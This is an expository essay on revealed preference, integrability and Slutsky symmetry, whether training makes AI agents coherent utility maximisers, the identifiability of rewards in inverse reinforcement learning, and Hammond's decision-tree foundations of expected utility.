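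Samuelson asked in 1953 whether it would be enough to rule out cycles up to some fixed length. It is not enough when there are more than two goods. Wayne Shafer showed in 1977 that with three goods the shortest cycle can be as long as we like. *Cycle-preserving extension of demand functions to new commodities* (Peters and Wakker, 1996) extended this result to any larger number of goods by adding goods to a shopper's choices without changing the length of the shortest cycle. *Essays on Revealed Preference* (Heufer, 2009) later gave a single method of proof that covers both two goods and more than two.

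Even if Alice tests every group of a thousand purchases that Bob could make and finds no cycle, he may still be only locally coherent. Afriat's theorem doesn't help her avoid this problem, because it requires her to check a whole record of purchases together.

We can still describe such a shopper with utility functions, but it takes more than one. In *The Theory of Weak Revealed Preference*, Aguiar, Hjertstrand and Serrano (2019) attach a separate "local" utility function to each pairwise choice. They also find that the usual methods for inferring preferences and welfare from purchases may give too little information about shoppers who satisfy only the weak axiom.

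### Trade-offs that do not fit together

Suppose Alice knows Bob's entire demand function, which gives what he buys at every combination of prices and income. For any basket of fruit, she can look up the prices at which he would buy it and work out how he trades off one fruit against another. If a banana costs twice as much as an apple at those prices, he is willing to give up about two apples for one more banana. Economists call the problem of recovering a utility function from such trade-offs the integrability problem.

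Write gᵢ(x) for the price of good i at which Bob buys basket x. A smooth utility function u that explains his purchases must satisfy

(∂u/∂xᵢ) / (∂u/∂xⱼ) = gᵢ(x) / gⱼ(x)

for every pair of goods. With n goods there are n − 1 independent ratios, but only one unknown function. For two goods this gives one equation, and Alice can solve it by drawing curves that follow Bob's trade-off from basket to basket, like contour lines on a map. For three goods it gives two equations for the same function, so the function is overdetermined. Bob's trade-offs at each basket now define a small flat patch, and these patches may not join up into surfaces.

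They join up only if the trade-offs satisfy a further condition. For three goods it is

g₁(∂g₂/∂x₃ − ∂g₃/∂x₂) + g₂(∂g₃/∂x₁ − ∂g₁/∂x₃) + g₃(∂g₁/∂x₂ − ∂g₂/∂x₁) = 0.

Apart from their signs, the brackets are the components of the curl in vector calculus, from which Jiang and colleagues took the term "curl". With n goods there are (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 independent conditions of this kind, which means none for two goods, one for three and 36 for ten. There are equally many independent triangle conditions when n options are compared in pairs.

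Gale's shopper violates the condition. Samuelson called such a person "easily cheated" and described how a series of trades can leave him worse off. Suppose Bob starts with one apple and always trades at the rate he considers fair. He exchanges the apple for 0.83 bananas, the bananas for 0.69 cherries, and the cherries for 0.57 apples. He was indifferent to each trade, but he has lost 43% of his apple.

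Each of the three exchanges involves only two goods, so nothing is wrong with Bob's preferences in any one of them. Hosoya proves more generally that Bob's preferences are transitive among any three baskets that contain some of every fruit and lie in a single plane through the origin. Transitivity fails only when Alice moves between planes.

Alice can also detect the problem directly from demand. Let fᵢ be Bob's demand for good i, pⱼ the price of good j and m his income. The Slutsky matrix, named after the economist Eugen Slutsky, has the entries

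sᵢⱼ = ∂fᵢ/∂pⱼ + fⱼ · ∂fᵢ/∂m.

Each entry in the Slutsky matrix gives the effect on Bob's demand for good i when good j becomes more expensive and he receives just enough extra income to afford his old basket. If Bob maximises a utility function, this matrix must be symmetric.

To see why, let E be the least Bob has to spend to reach a given utility. If the price of apples rises by a cent, E rises by about a cent for each apple he buys, so the derivative of E with respect to a good's price is the quantity of that good he demands. The entry sᵢⱼ is therefore the second derivative of E with respect to pᵢ and pⱼ, and since the order of differentiation doesn't matter, sᵢⱼ = sⱼᵢ. Demand for every good has to come from the same function E, which makes the problem overdetermined.

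When all three fruits cost $1 and Gale's shopper has $3, he buys one of each. If bananas then cost a cent more and Alice gives him a cent to compensate, he buys about 0.037 more apples. If apples cost a cent more instead, with the same compensation, he buys about 0.003 fewer bananas. The corresponding entries in the Slutsky matrix are 11/3 and −1/3. They would have to be equal if he were maximising a utility function, so no utility function can explain his demand. Hosoya gives this as the shortest proof because it doesn't require an ingenious cycle.

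Symmetry is one of two conditions on the matrix. The other, negative semi-definiteness, means roughly that Bob doesn't buy more of a good when its price rises and he is compensated for the increase. Anyone who satisfies the weak axiom meets this second condition, including Gale's shopper. *The Relationship between Consumer Theories with and without Utility Maximization* (2024) separates the assumptions behind the two conditions, and notes that Pareto tried in 1909 to develop a consumer theory without the assumption that corresponds to symmetry.

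Together the two conditions are enough to ensure that Bob's demand fits a utility function. *Non-Smooth Integrability Theory* (2022) shows that this holds even if his demand function has kinks, provided that he spends his whole budget and his demand never changes too abruptly. If his Slutsky matrix satisfies both conditions at almost all prices and incomes, Alice can construct his utility function by solving a differential equation. Local tests can therefore establish global coherence, but only if they include symmetry and Bob passes them almost everywhere.

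### Training agents to be locally coherent

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI alignment researcher, thinks that training can make an agent globally coherent even if no part of the agent enforces coherence. In a 2021 dialogue with Ngo, he imagines an agent that buys something for five apples on Monday, sells it for two oranges on Tuesday and then trades the oranges for four apples, ending up one apple short. If training corrects such losses, it makes the agent's separate decisions consistent with one another. Yudkowsky describes the result as an imperfect shadow of utility maximisation.

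He compares it to reasoning about arithmetic, where a long chain of correct steps leads to a true statement about the numbers even though nobody has checked each step against every number.

The trades in Yudkowsky's example form a triangle of apples, oranges and the thing the agent bought. Jiang and colleagues treat exchange rates like preferences by taking logarithms, which turns a chain of trades into a sum. The loss of one apple in five is then a curl. If training removes every such loss, the curl part disappears, but a harmonic part may remain.

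Whether it does depends on which choices come up in training. An agent might learn to trade apples for bananas in one task and cherries for dates in another, without ever facing all three pairwise choices among any three goods. Training could then leave it with preferences like the ring, which has no inconsistent triangle because it has no complete triangles. When an agent chooses from budgets, checking small groups of choices is not enough even if every budget comes up.

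The essay *Consequentialists*, a sympathetic reading of Yudkowsky, suggests why such gaps might be rare. It argues that coherence helps an agent mainly by making it more efficient on average, and only secondarily by making it hard to exploit. For example, an animal hunts better if all its reflexes value calories at the same rate. Calories would then serve as the common reference, like the orange that Alice compared with every fruit in the ring. If training also covers trades between most goods and some shared resource, such as money or energy, then triangles fill most loops. This seems the best argument for Yudkowsky's picture, and the training needn't be perfect, because the triangle theorem tolerates small errors.

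Training may also penalise long loops directly if the agent completes them and loses something. The essay *Agency and Coherence* argues that this pressure is much stronger among rivals, because they look for incoherence and exploit it, whereas a passive environment produces traps only by chance. Most machine learning systems train alone and so face weaker pressure, though the author expects it to add up over enough training.

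A reader of the essay objects that coherence also has disadvantages. An agent that makes a mistake in 1% of its steps but takes 1% less time on each will usually beat a perfectly coherent one on tasks of up to 68 steps, because it has a better than even chance of making no mistakes on tasks of that length.

The comparison with arithmetic assumes that an agent's trades all depend on the same set of values, which training may not ensure. Correct steps in arithmetic lead to true conclusions because they are all about the same numbers. The table of Fibonacci numbers in *Coherence of Caches and Agents* works in the same way, as do Bellman equations, which relate the value of each situation to the values of those that can follow it. An agent that looked up one stored value for each good before every trade would be globally coherent for the same reason. But training could instead produce an agent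 with a separate habit for each kind of trade, and four such habits are enough to create the ring.

Hard problems contain many subproblems, and Yudkowsky expects training on them to usually find patterns that work across all the subproblems before it finds a separate solution to each. He may well be right, but this is an empirical claim about training that none of the theorems above supports.

He also complains about people who dismiss coherence theorems on the grounds that identifying a unique utility function takes infinitely many choices. He is right that an agent can be coherent even if nobody can work out its exact utilities. But the ring raises a different problem, because no utility function fits even its four comparisons.

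## Recovering rewards from behaviour in many environments

So far, Alice has mostly offered Bob separate choices, each of which led straight to an outcome. A mouse in a maze is harder to interpret, because each turn also determines which turns it can take next. If it goes left at a fork, it may like the left-hand passage, or it may be heading for cheese further along.

Computer scientists describe such situations with a Markov decision process, which has five parts:

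- **States**, such as the squares of a maze.
- **Actions**, such as moving left or staying put.
- **Transition probabilities.** P(s′|s, a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. It depends only on s and a, and not on how the agent reached s.
- **A reward function** R, which gives the value of each step to the agent.
- **A discount factor** γ, at least 0 and less than 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

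The agent tries to maximise the expected value of R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, where Rₜ is its reward at step t. If γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as the same reward now. A policy is optimal if no other policy does better from any state. The four parts other than the reward function make up the environment. Alice knows the environment, sees the agent's optimal policy and wants to work out the rewards.

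### Which rewards make a policy optimal

In 2000 the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave an exact condition for this. Suppose for now that the reward depends only on the state the agent enters. Let P_π be the matrix of transition probabilities when the agent follows its policy π, and P_a the matrix when it takes action a in every state. Then, in the form Amin and Singh use, π is optimal if and only if

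(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R equals R + γP_πR + γ²P_π²R + …, so it gives the value of each state to an agent that follows π from there. The condition means that the agent cannot gain by taking another action once and then returning to π. The condition is linear in R, so each policy Alice observes gives her a set of linear inequalities, just as Bob's choices between fruits did. The feasible set contains the rewards that satisfy all these inequalities.

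Take a mouse in a corridor of three rooms, with γ = 0.9. It always moves right until it reaches the right-hand room, and then stays there. The condition reduces to two inequalities:

R(right) ≥ R(middle)

0.9·R(right) + 0.1·R(middle) ≥ R(left)

If the right-hand room is worth 1 and the middle room 0, the left-hand room could be worth anything up to 0.9, even −1,000. Alice has seen everything the mouse does in this corridor, but she still can't tell whether it dislikes the left-hand room or likes it nearly as much as the one it runs to.

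### Bonuses that cancel out

Some of this uncertainty arises because Alice sees only which action is best, and not by how much. But some would remain even if she could measure exactly how much better each action was. Suppose we change the mouse's rewards by adding 0.9 whenever it enters the middle room, subtracting 1 whenever it leaves, and subtracting 0.1 for every step it stays there. If the mouse enters the room and leaves on the next step, the charge for leaving comes one step later than the bonus, so it counts for 0.9 × 1 and cancels the bonus exactly. If the mouse stays longer, the charge for leaving is discounted further, but the 0.1 charges make up the difference. The change therefore gives the mouse no reason to behave differently.

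This is an example of potential shaping. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, and replace the reward for a step from s to s′ with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

When we add up the discounted rewards, all the potentials cancel except the first, so every policy's total changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. In the example, the middle room has a potential of 1 and the others 0. Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch recount in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021).

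So if Alice allows rewards to depend on the whole step, including where it starts and ends, she can't remove this ambiguity by rebuilding the maze. She would need an agent with a different discount factor, for which the bonuses no longer cancel. If she assumes that rewards depend only on the state the agent enters, she rules out most shaped rewards and can learn much more by rebuilding the maze.

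### An experimenter who can build anything

Amin and Singh make this assumption and let the observer choose the environments. They distinguish two reasons why the observer may fail to find the reward function. No experiment can remove representational unidentifiability, which consists of the choice of unit and zero and the possibility that the rewards are constant. Experimental unidentifiability arises when the environments tried so far are not informative enough, and the observer can reduce it by trying others.

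In one of their mazes, an agent takes the shortest path to a square x from wherever it starts. It may care only about x, or it may also like another square y and pass through y when doing so adds no steps. Its behaviour in a second maze shows that it also likes y. In a third, x is 11 steps away and y only 4, and the agent goes to y. If it stays where it ends up, nothing else in the maze matters to it, and γ is 0.8, then y must be worth at least 0.8⁷ (about 21%) as much as x.

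Two non-constant reward functions lead to the same optimal policies in every environment if and only if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. The "if" direction of this theorem is easy to prove. Adding c to every reward adds c/(1 − γ) to every policy's total discounted reward, where γ is the discount factor, and multiplying every reward by a positive number multiplies every total by that number. Neither change affects which policies are optimal.

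For the other direction, rescale both reward functions so that their worst state is worth 0 and their best state 1. If they still differ, agents maximising them will behave differently in some environment. Suppose the functions agree about which states are best and worst, but the first values state s at 0.3 and the second at 0.5. In an environment where the agent can, at every step, either go to s or take a gamble with a 40% chance of the best state and a 60% chance of the worst, the first agent always gambles and the second always goes to s. If the functions disagree about which state is best or worst, a choice between two states is enough to distinguish the agents.

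Von Neumann and Morgenstern found the same uniqueness for utilities over lotteries. The separating environment is a standard gamble in the form of a maze. Amin and Singh turn the idea into a two-stage method.

In the first stage, Alice looks for the best state with a knockout tournament. She pairs up the states and builds an environment in which the agent can stay where it is or move to the other state in its pair. If the agent stays in s and moves to s from the other state, then s is at least as good as the other state. One environment tests all the pairs at once, because Alice sees what the agent does in every state. Each round halves the number of candidates. She looks for the worst state with a similar tournament.

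In the second stage, she turns the best and worst states into traps that the agent can't leave. In every other state, it can either stay forever or take a gamble that sends it to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. If the worst state is worth 0 and the best 1, the gamble is worth 1 − α. Here is her search for a state that is actually worth 0.3:

| Environment | Chance of the worst state | Worth of the gamble | The agent | Possible values left |
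|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.5 | gambles | 0 to 0.5 |
| 2 | 75% | 0.25 | stays | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 3 | 62.5% | 0.375 | gambles | 0.25 to 0.375 |
| 4 | 68.75% | 0.3125 | gambles | 0.25 to 0.3125 |
| 5 | 71.875% | 0.28125 | stays | 0.28125 to 0.3125 |
| 6 | 70.3125% | 0.296875 | stays | 0.296875 to 0.3125 |

Each state has its own α, so Alice can run this search for all of them in the same six environments. For d states and a permitted error of ε, the tournaments take about log₂ d environments each and the gambles about log₂(1/ε), for a total of O(log(d/ε)). With 100 states and an error of 0.001, she needs 24 environments, and doubling the number of states adds two more.

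The method requires Alice to be able to move the agent from any state to any other. The agent must understand the new rules each time the environment changes, and must value a state the same way however it got there. Amin and Singh themselves think it unrealistic that an experimenter could control an environment so completely.

### Choosing among mazes

They therefore consider an experimenter who can only choose from a fixed list of environments, such as mazes with walls in different places. With this restriction, the choice of the next maze matters. Their greedy method calculates how much of the feasible set each maze would eliminate in the worst case, over everything the agent might want and do. It picks the maze with the largest guaranteed reduction, observes the agent in it, and repeats.

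Looking only one maze ahead works well because a maze never rules out more candidates after other experiments than it would have before them. If the best possible strategy could guarantee to eliminate a certain share of the candidates with ten mazes, this greedy method needs about 46 to guarantee the same share to within one percentage point. In general, the greedy method needs more mazes than the best strategy by a logarithmic factor.

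Amin and Singh tested this on simulated agents in a 10 × 10 grid with γ = 0.8. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the other 94 had a reward of 0. They measured error as the largest difference between the estimated and true reward of any square.

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| One maze, best result among many mazes and settings | above 5 |
| 25 mazes, better of two random methods | 0.97 |
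| 25 mazes, greedy method | 0.27 |

An error of nearly 1 means the observer might still mistake a square worth 1 for a worthless one. The random methods had also almost stopped improving, while the greedy method was still getting better and had reached an error of 0.97 after only 16 mazes. Even so, the feasible set contained many reward functions, and the program had to pick one. Its rule favoured rewards that were zero in most places, which suited these mazes. The rewards of a mouse with mild likes and dislikes all over the grid would probably be harder to infer.

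### Agents that choose with noise

Real agents don't take the same action every time. This variation helps Alice if she knows what form the noise takes, as with Bob's noisy choices between fruits.

The economist John Rust introduced the standard model in 1987, in a study of Harold Zurcher's decisions about when to replace bus engines. In this model, the decision-maker always takes the best action, but some of the reasons are invisible to the observer. At each step, every action gets an extra random payoff that only the decision-maker sees. If these payoffs are independent and follow what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution, the probability of taking action a in state s is

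π(a|s) = e^(Q(s, a)/λ) / Σ e^(Q(s, b)/λ), where the sum is over all actions b.

Q(s, a) is the long-run value of taking action a in state s, and λ measures the amount of noise. This is the logit formula again, with long-run values in place of utilities. Computer scientists derived the same formula by assuming that the agent gets a bonus for randomising, proportional to the entropy of its policy. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that the two models predict the same behaviour, so data on the agent's behaviour cannot distinguish them. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find the economists' version more plausible because it is unclear why people would care about the entropy of their own policy.

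Suppose a mouse at a fork turns left three times out of four. The left-hand door leads to room X and the right-hand door to room Y, and the mouse stays in whichever room it enters. With λ = 1, the logarithm of the odds gives

[r(left) − r(right)] + γ·[V(X) − V(Y)] = ln 3 ≈ 1.1,

where r is the reward for the turn itself and V is the value of being in a room. Alice now has an equation instead of an inequality, but it has two unknowns. The mouse may like turning left, or prefer what is in room X, or both.

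Cao and colleagues show exactly how much remains unknown in general. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards. The probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers. That leaves one free value per state, and whatever values v(s) we choose, there is exactly one reward function that produces both them and the observed policy:

r(s, a) = λ·log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ·Σ P(s′|s, a)·v(s′).

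The last two terms are a potential shaping. The economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar had already proved in 2002 that two reward functions in Rust's model lead to the same choices only if they differ in this way.

If we set every v(s) to 0, the reward for an action is λ times the logarithm of how often the agent takes it. This is a noisy version of the tailor-made utility function, since it attributes each action to the agent liking it. But *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) shows that it gives the correct difference in value between any two policies in the same environment. It differs from the true rewards only by shaping, which changes every policy's total by the same amount. Alice can therefore calculate how much the mouse would lose by always turning right, without knowing what it likes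 about the left.

She can't use it to predict what happens when the environment changes. If she swaps the two rooms, a mouse that likes turning left will keep turning left, but a mouse that likes room X will start turning right. Rawat and Rust say this is why economists care about finding the true rewards. Economists want to predict the effects of policies that nobody has tried, such as a large cut in Denmark's very high tax on new cars.

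### When two environments are enough

Swapping the rooms also gives Alice the second equation she needs:

- If the mouse still turns left three times out of four, it likes turning left and is indifferent between the rooms.
- If it now turns right three times out of four, it cares only about the rooms.
- If it turns each way equally often, the turn and the room each contribute about 0.55.

But she still doesn't know how much the mouse likes being at the fork. Both turns begin there in both environments, so a bonus for being at the fork would never affect a choice.

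Cao and colleagues turn this into a general condition. Suppose two agents share a reward function but have different transition probabilities, P₁ and P₂, or different discount factors, γ₁ and γ₂. The pair of environments is value-distinguishing if

w₁(s) − γ₁·Σ P₁(s′|s, a)·w₁(s′) = w₂(s) − γ₂·Σ P₂(s′|s, a)·w₂(s′)

can hold for all states and actions only when w₁ or w₂ is constant. The two policies then identify the reward function up to an added constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates the condition in terms of shaping. Identification fails if some potential in the first environment and some potential in the second change the rewards in exactly the same way. At the fork, giving the fork a potential in both environments does this.

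Amin and Singh could identify rewards only up to scale and an additive constant. When behaviour is noisy, Alice can fix the scale only by measuring rewards in units of noise, because a mouse with rewards twice as large and twice as much noise would behave identically. Van der Laan and colleagues therefore treat setting λ = 1 as a convention about units.

The condition is awkward to check directly, so *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives an equivalent test that a computer can run. The test places the matrices I − γ₁P₁ₐ and I − γ₂P₂ₐ side by side for each action a, then stacks the results for all actions. With n states, the stacked matrix has 2n columns, and the rewards are identified up to a constant if and only if its rank is 2n − 1.

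Environments with no special structure seem to meet the rank condition easily. In 100 random trials with 18 states and five actions, the rank was always 35, as required. Two versions of a 100-square grid also met the condition, although they differed only in how often the agent slipped onto a neighbouring square.

Observing two agents in the same environment can be enough to recover the reward function they share, if one is more patient than the other. An impatient agent responds mainly to immediate rewards and a patient one more to later rewards, so comparing their behaviour helps separate the two kinds of reward. Rolland and colleagues show that this works unless there is a non-constant function of the state whose expected value at the next step never depends on the agent's action. It may be hard to find two agents that differ in patience but want the same things, so a single agent whose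 surroundings change over time may be a more realistic source of data.

When part of the state changes regardless of the agent's actions, we cannot identify the rewards, however many agents or environments we observe. For example, a farmer may enjoy rain for its own sake, but the rain comes whatever the farmer does, so the farmer's choices cannot reveal that enjoyment.

Predicting behaviour in a third environment can require less than identifying the rewards. An observer can predict behaviour there if and only if observing it would teach them nothing new about the rewards. Rolland and colleagues simulated a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates independently of its decisions. With 400 states, identifying the rewards required a rank of 799, but the rank was only 552. Data from two mildly volatile environments nevertheless predicted the firm's policy in a much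 more volatile one. In a grid where agents couldn't control the wind's direction, observing them in four wind patterns was enough to predict behaviour in others.

All these tests assume that Alice knows the transition probabilities. If she has to estimate them, a small error can raise the rank and make an uninformative pair of environments look informative. Rolland and colleagues give a safety margin that guards against this.

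### Making do with one environment

Economists often have data from only one environment and can't change that environment, so they usually assume that they know the reward for one action, called the anchor action, in every state. In Rust's study, the anchor action was replacing the engine, and the model included the cost of replacement.

Magnac and Thesmar proved that an anchor identifies all the other rewards if the transition probabilities and the discount factor are known. Suppose the anchor action in state s is a₀ and has a reward of 0. With λ = 1,

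V(s) = γ·Σ P(s′|s, a₀)·V(s′) − log π(a₀|s).

The first term is the value of taking the anchor action. The second term is larger when the agent takes that action less often, since other actions must then be worth more. This gives one equation per state, and together the equations determine every state's value uniquely. The other rewards can then be calculated from these values.

Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction, because it doesn't limit which behaviour the model can fit. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Both descriptions are fair, but the second matters more for predicting behaviour after a change. Suppose Alice assumes that turning right and sitting in either room are each worth 0. She will conclude that turning left is worth 1.1. If the mouse was really after the cheese in room X, her rewards will fit its behaviour perfectly but give the wrong prediction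 when she swaps the rooms.

Restricting the form of the reward function can also help. In the simulated firm, the observer could assume that the reward was a weighted sum of output, remaining capital and investment. They could then identify all three weights exactly from two environments, even though the productivity shocks made exact identification impossible for a general reward function. If the reward depends only on the state, a single noisy agent may be enough, provided the environment satisfies the same condition that lets the observer identify a more general reward from two agents with different levels of patience.

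Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a popular method, relies on a restriction of this kind. It trains a classifier to distinguish an expert's steps from a learner's, and tries to split what the classifier learns into a reward and a potential. According to Kang, this split is reliable only if the reward depends on the state alone, actions have deterministic effects, the states are sufficiently connected and covered by the data, and training reaches an exact equilibrium. If any of these conditions fails, shaping again makes the reward ambiguous.

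A deadline can sometimes take the place of a second environment. On the last step, an agent has only its immediate reward and any final payoff to consider, so its choices show which immediate rewards it prefers. Earlier choices then show how it values later rewards. Cao and colleagues prove that this can identify rewards up to a constant if the rewards don't change over time and Alice knows the final payoff. In an environment without chance, it works if the agent can stay in its starting state and has at least one step more than it needs to reach any other state. Rawat and Rust cite work from 2024 in which experts with different planning horizons reveal their discount factor as well as their rewards.

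Applications may not need a fully identified reward. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is a reward model for Google Maps, with 360 million parameters and data from 110 million trips. The model learned how travellers weigh factors such as traffic, distance and scenery, and its recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%.

### Attitudes to risk

An agent that maximises its expected total reward is indifferent between a total of 100 for certain and an even chance of 200 or nothing. Many people would take the certain 100. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, allow for this by applying a utility function U to the total. The agent maximises the expected value of

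U(R₁ + R₂ + … + R_H),

where H is the number of steps. They assume that the observer already knows the rewards, which might be sums of money, and wants to find U. It must be continuous and strictly increasing, and they fix its values at the smallest and largest possible totals to settle the zero and the unit.

Such an agent may act differently in the same state depending on what it has already earned. In their example, someone can take a safe €50 or a risky option that pays either €150 or nothing. They expect most people to take the €50 if they have earned nothing so far, but to take the risk if they already have €1,000. A policy that depends only on the current state can't describe this. An observer could add past earnings to the state, but the number of states might then grow exponentially with the number of steps.

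If the effects of actions are certain, U doesn't affect behaviour, because every increasing function ranks guaranteed totals in the same way. Alice therefore needs environments that involve chance, and one is rarely enough. Suppose Bob has earned nothing and takes the €50 over an even chance of €150 or nothing. With U(0) = 0, this shows only that U(50) is at least half of U(150). He is averse to risk, but could be slightly or extremely so. Lazzati and Metelli prove that two utility functions can fit the same behaviour in one environment and yet share no optimal policy after the transition probabilities or the rewards change.

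They also prove that observing behaviour in more environments can solve the problem. U is unique if there are at least three states, two actions and two steps, and the observer sees all the optimal deterministic policies under every possible combination of transition probabilities and rewards.

To see why, suppose Bob works for two days and can earn up to €100 a day. Alice can offer him a choice between a certain total of €50 and a gamble in which he earns nothing on the first day and either €100 or nothing on the second. The odds at which he is indifferent show where U(50), his utility from earning €50 in total, lies between U(0) and U(100). She can make similar measurements between €50 and €150 by paying him €50 on the first day of the gamble, and between €100 and €200 by paying him €100. These ranges overlap, so she can join her measurements into a single curve from €0 to €200. She needs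 to see all the optimal policies to tell when Bob is indifferent, because both choices are then optimal.

Lazzati and Metelli also asked 15 members of their lab what they would do in a five-step problem with monetary rewards. Ten gave answers that depended on how much they had already collected. The sample was small and unusual, and the choices were hypothetical, but the result suggests that people's choices commonly depend on the rewards they have already received, which the usual models leave out.

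Finding the rewards and the attitude to risk together is harder, and Lazzati and Metelli leave it for later work. In a one-step choice, behaviour depends on U and R only through U(R). If Bob turns down a gamble on a holiday, Alice can't tell whether he dislikes the risk or just doesn't think the holiday would be much better than staying at home.

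## Consistency across decision trees and over time

Someone might refuse a gamble after earning nothing but take the same gamble after earning €1,000. They have a reason to choose differently, because their earlier earnings affect how much money they end up with. The economist Peter Hammond asked what must be true of an agent if the past can matter only by changing the consequences the agent can still bring about. He used decision trees, in which the agent may have to make several choices in a row.

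Hammond told Mongin (*Interview of Peter J. Hammond*, 2019) that he had wanted a better argument for transitivity than the money pump, in which a trader repeatedly takes money from an agent with circular preferences. The usual version ignores that agents may pay less for each trade as they get poorer. He found his argument in the mid-1970s, and in 1980 he realised that it would also yield the independence axiom if he added chance nodes to the decision trees.

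### Three conditions on behaviour

A decision tree has a finite number of nodes, of three kinds:

- **Decision nodes**, where the agent picks the next branch.
- **Chance nodes**, where a lottery with known probabilities picks it.
- **Terminal nodes**, where the agent receives a consequence, such as an apple.

A node and everything that can follow it form a subtree. A plan specifies a move at every decision node, so each plan gives the agent a lottery over consequences.

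Hammond describes an agent by a rule that lists one or more acceptable moves at each decision node. A lottery is acceptable if the agent can end up with it by making only acceptable moves. The rule contains more information than Alice usually has, because she sees only the move Bob makes.

Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, gives three conditions:

1. **Unrestricted domain.** The rule lists at least one acceptable move at every decision node of every finite tree.
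2. **Consistency.** The acceptable moves at a node are the same in the whole tree as in a subtree taken alone.
3. **Consequentialism.** If two trees make the same lotteries available, the same lotteries are acceptable in both.

### From trees to a ranking

The first condition gives a complete ranking almost immediately. Alice offers Bob a tree with one decision node, which leads to either an apple or a banana. At least one of the moves must be acceptable. If only the move to the apple is acceptable, he prefers the apple, and if both moves are, we count him as indifferent. But someone who couldn't compare the two fruits and picked arbitrarily would behave like someone who was indifferent, so the theorem shows only that Bob acts as if he had a complete ranking. Grilo (2026) notes this limit in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, a summary of Hammond's theorems with readers'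 comments.

For transitivity, take the Bob whose choices are circular. He accepts only the apple from apple and banana, only the banana from banana and cherry, and only the cherry from cherry and apple. Alice builds a tree in which he can take a cherry at once or move to a second node, where he chooses between an apple and a banana. By consistency he would take the apple there, so he can't end up with the banana. She then builds two more trees from the same fruits:

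| Offered first | Offered at the second node | Bob can't end up with |
|---|---|---|
| cherry | apple or banana | banana |
| apple | banana or cherry | cherry |
| banana | cherry or apple | apple |

All three trees make the same fruits available, so the same fruits must be acceptable in each. But each fruit is unacceptable in at least one tree, which leaves Bob with no acceptable move and violates the first condition.

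The general proof also covers ties. Suppose Bob ranks the apple at least as high as the banana, and the banana at least as high as the cherry. At least one of the three fruits must be acceptable when all are available. If the cherry is acceptable, then in the tree with banana and cherry at the second node, Bob may move to that node and take the banana there, so the banana is acceptable too. By the same argument, if the banana is acceptable, so is the apple. The apple is therefore acceptable in every case. It must remain acceptable when the second node offers only apple and cherry, so Bob ranks it at least as high as the cherry.

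Alice's decision tree for independence starts with a chance node. With probability 34%, it leads to a decision node where Bob chooses between $2,400 for certain and a lottery with a 33/34 chance of $2,500 and a 1/34 chance of nothing. With probability 66%, he gets a fixed prize and makes no choice.

| Prize in the other 66% of cases | Overall lottery if he takes the $2,400 | Overall lottery if he gambles |
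|---|---|---|
| $2,400 | $2,400 for certain | 33% chance of $2,500, 66% chance of $2,400, 1% chance of nothing |
| nothing | 34% chance of $2,400 | 33% chance of $2,500 |

These are the two choices in Allais' puzzle. The subtree that starts at the decision node is the same in both rows, so consistency requires Bob to make the same move in both. Consequentialism then requires him to choose the same way when Alice offers him the overall lotteries directly. Anyone who strictly prefers the certain $2,400 in the first row and the chance of $2,500 in the second therefore breaks one of the three conditions. The same argument works for any prizes, so it gives the independence axiom in general.

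If Bob has any complete and transitive ranking that satisfies independence, and always aims for the highest-ranked lottery available, he meets all three conditions, so the conditions imply nothing more than that.

The agent may still have no utility function. Suppose he cares first about his chance of getting an apple, and prefers bananas to cherries only when that chance is equal. He would then prefer a 50.1% chance of an apple, with a cherry otherwise, to a 50% chance of an apple, with a banana otherwise. The same is true if 50.1% is replaced by any other figure above 50%, but at exactly 50% he prefers the gamble with the banana. A utility function would have to assign a banana more utility than a cherry, but by less than any positive amount, which is impossible with real numbers.

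Hammond excludes such preferences with a continuity condition. It applies to a series of trees that differ only in their probabilities, where these approach the probabilities in a final tree, all of them positive. A move that is acceptable throughout the series must also be acceptable in the final tree. Bob breaks this condition when he switches at 50%. An agent that satisfies it and the other three conditions maximises expected utility, and its utility function is unique up to the choice of unit and zero.

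### Starting from pairs

An observer may know only how an agent chooses between pairs of lotteries. Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, asks whether these pairwise preferences could guide behaviour in every finite decision tree. The preferences are prerational if they can be extended to a rule for all such trees, and an agent following that rule avoids, at every node, consequences that it could predict it would regret.

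Regret here means recognising a mistake, not having bad luck. In an example Hammond takes from the statistician Leonard Savage, a man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio, which would bring the price to $2,228.41. The difference seems small next to the price of the car. Then he reflects that if he already owned the car, he would never pay $93.85 for a radio.

Preferences are prerational exactly when they are complete and transitive and satisfy independence. When the trees contain uncertain events without known probabilities, the preferences must also satisfy a version of Savage's sure-thing principle. For example, if two options differ only in what happens when it rains, Bob must rank them as he would if he knew it was raining.

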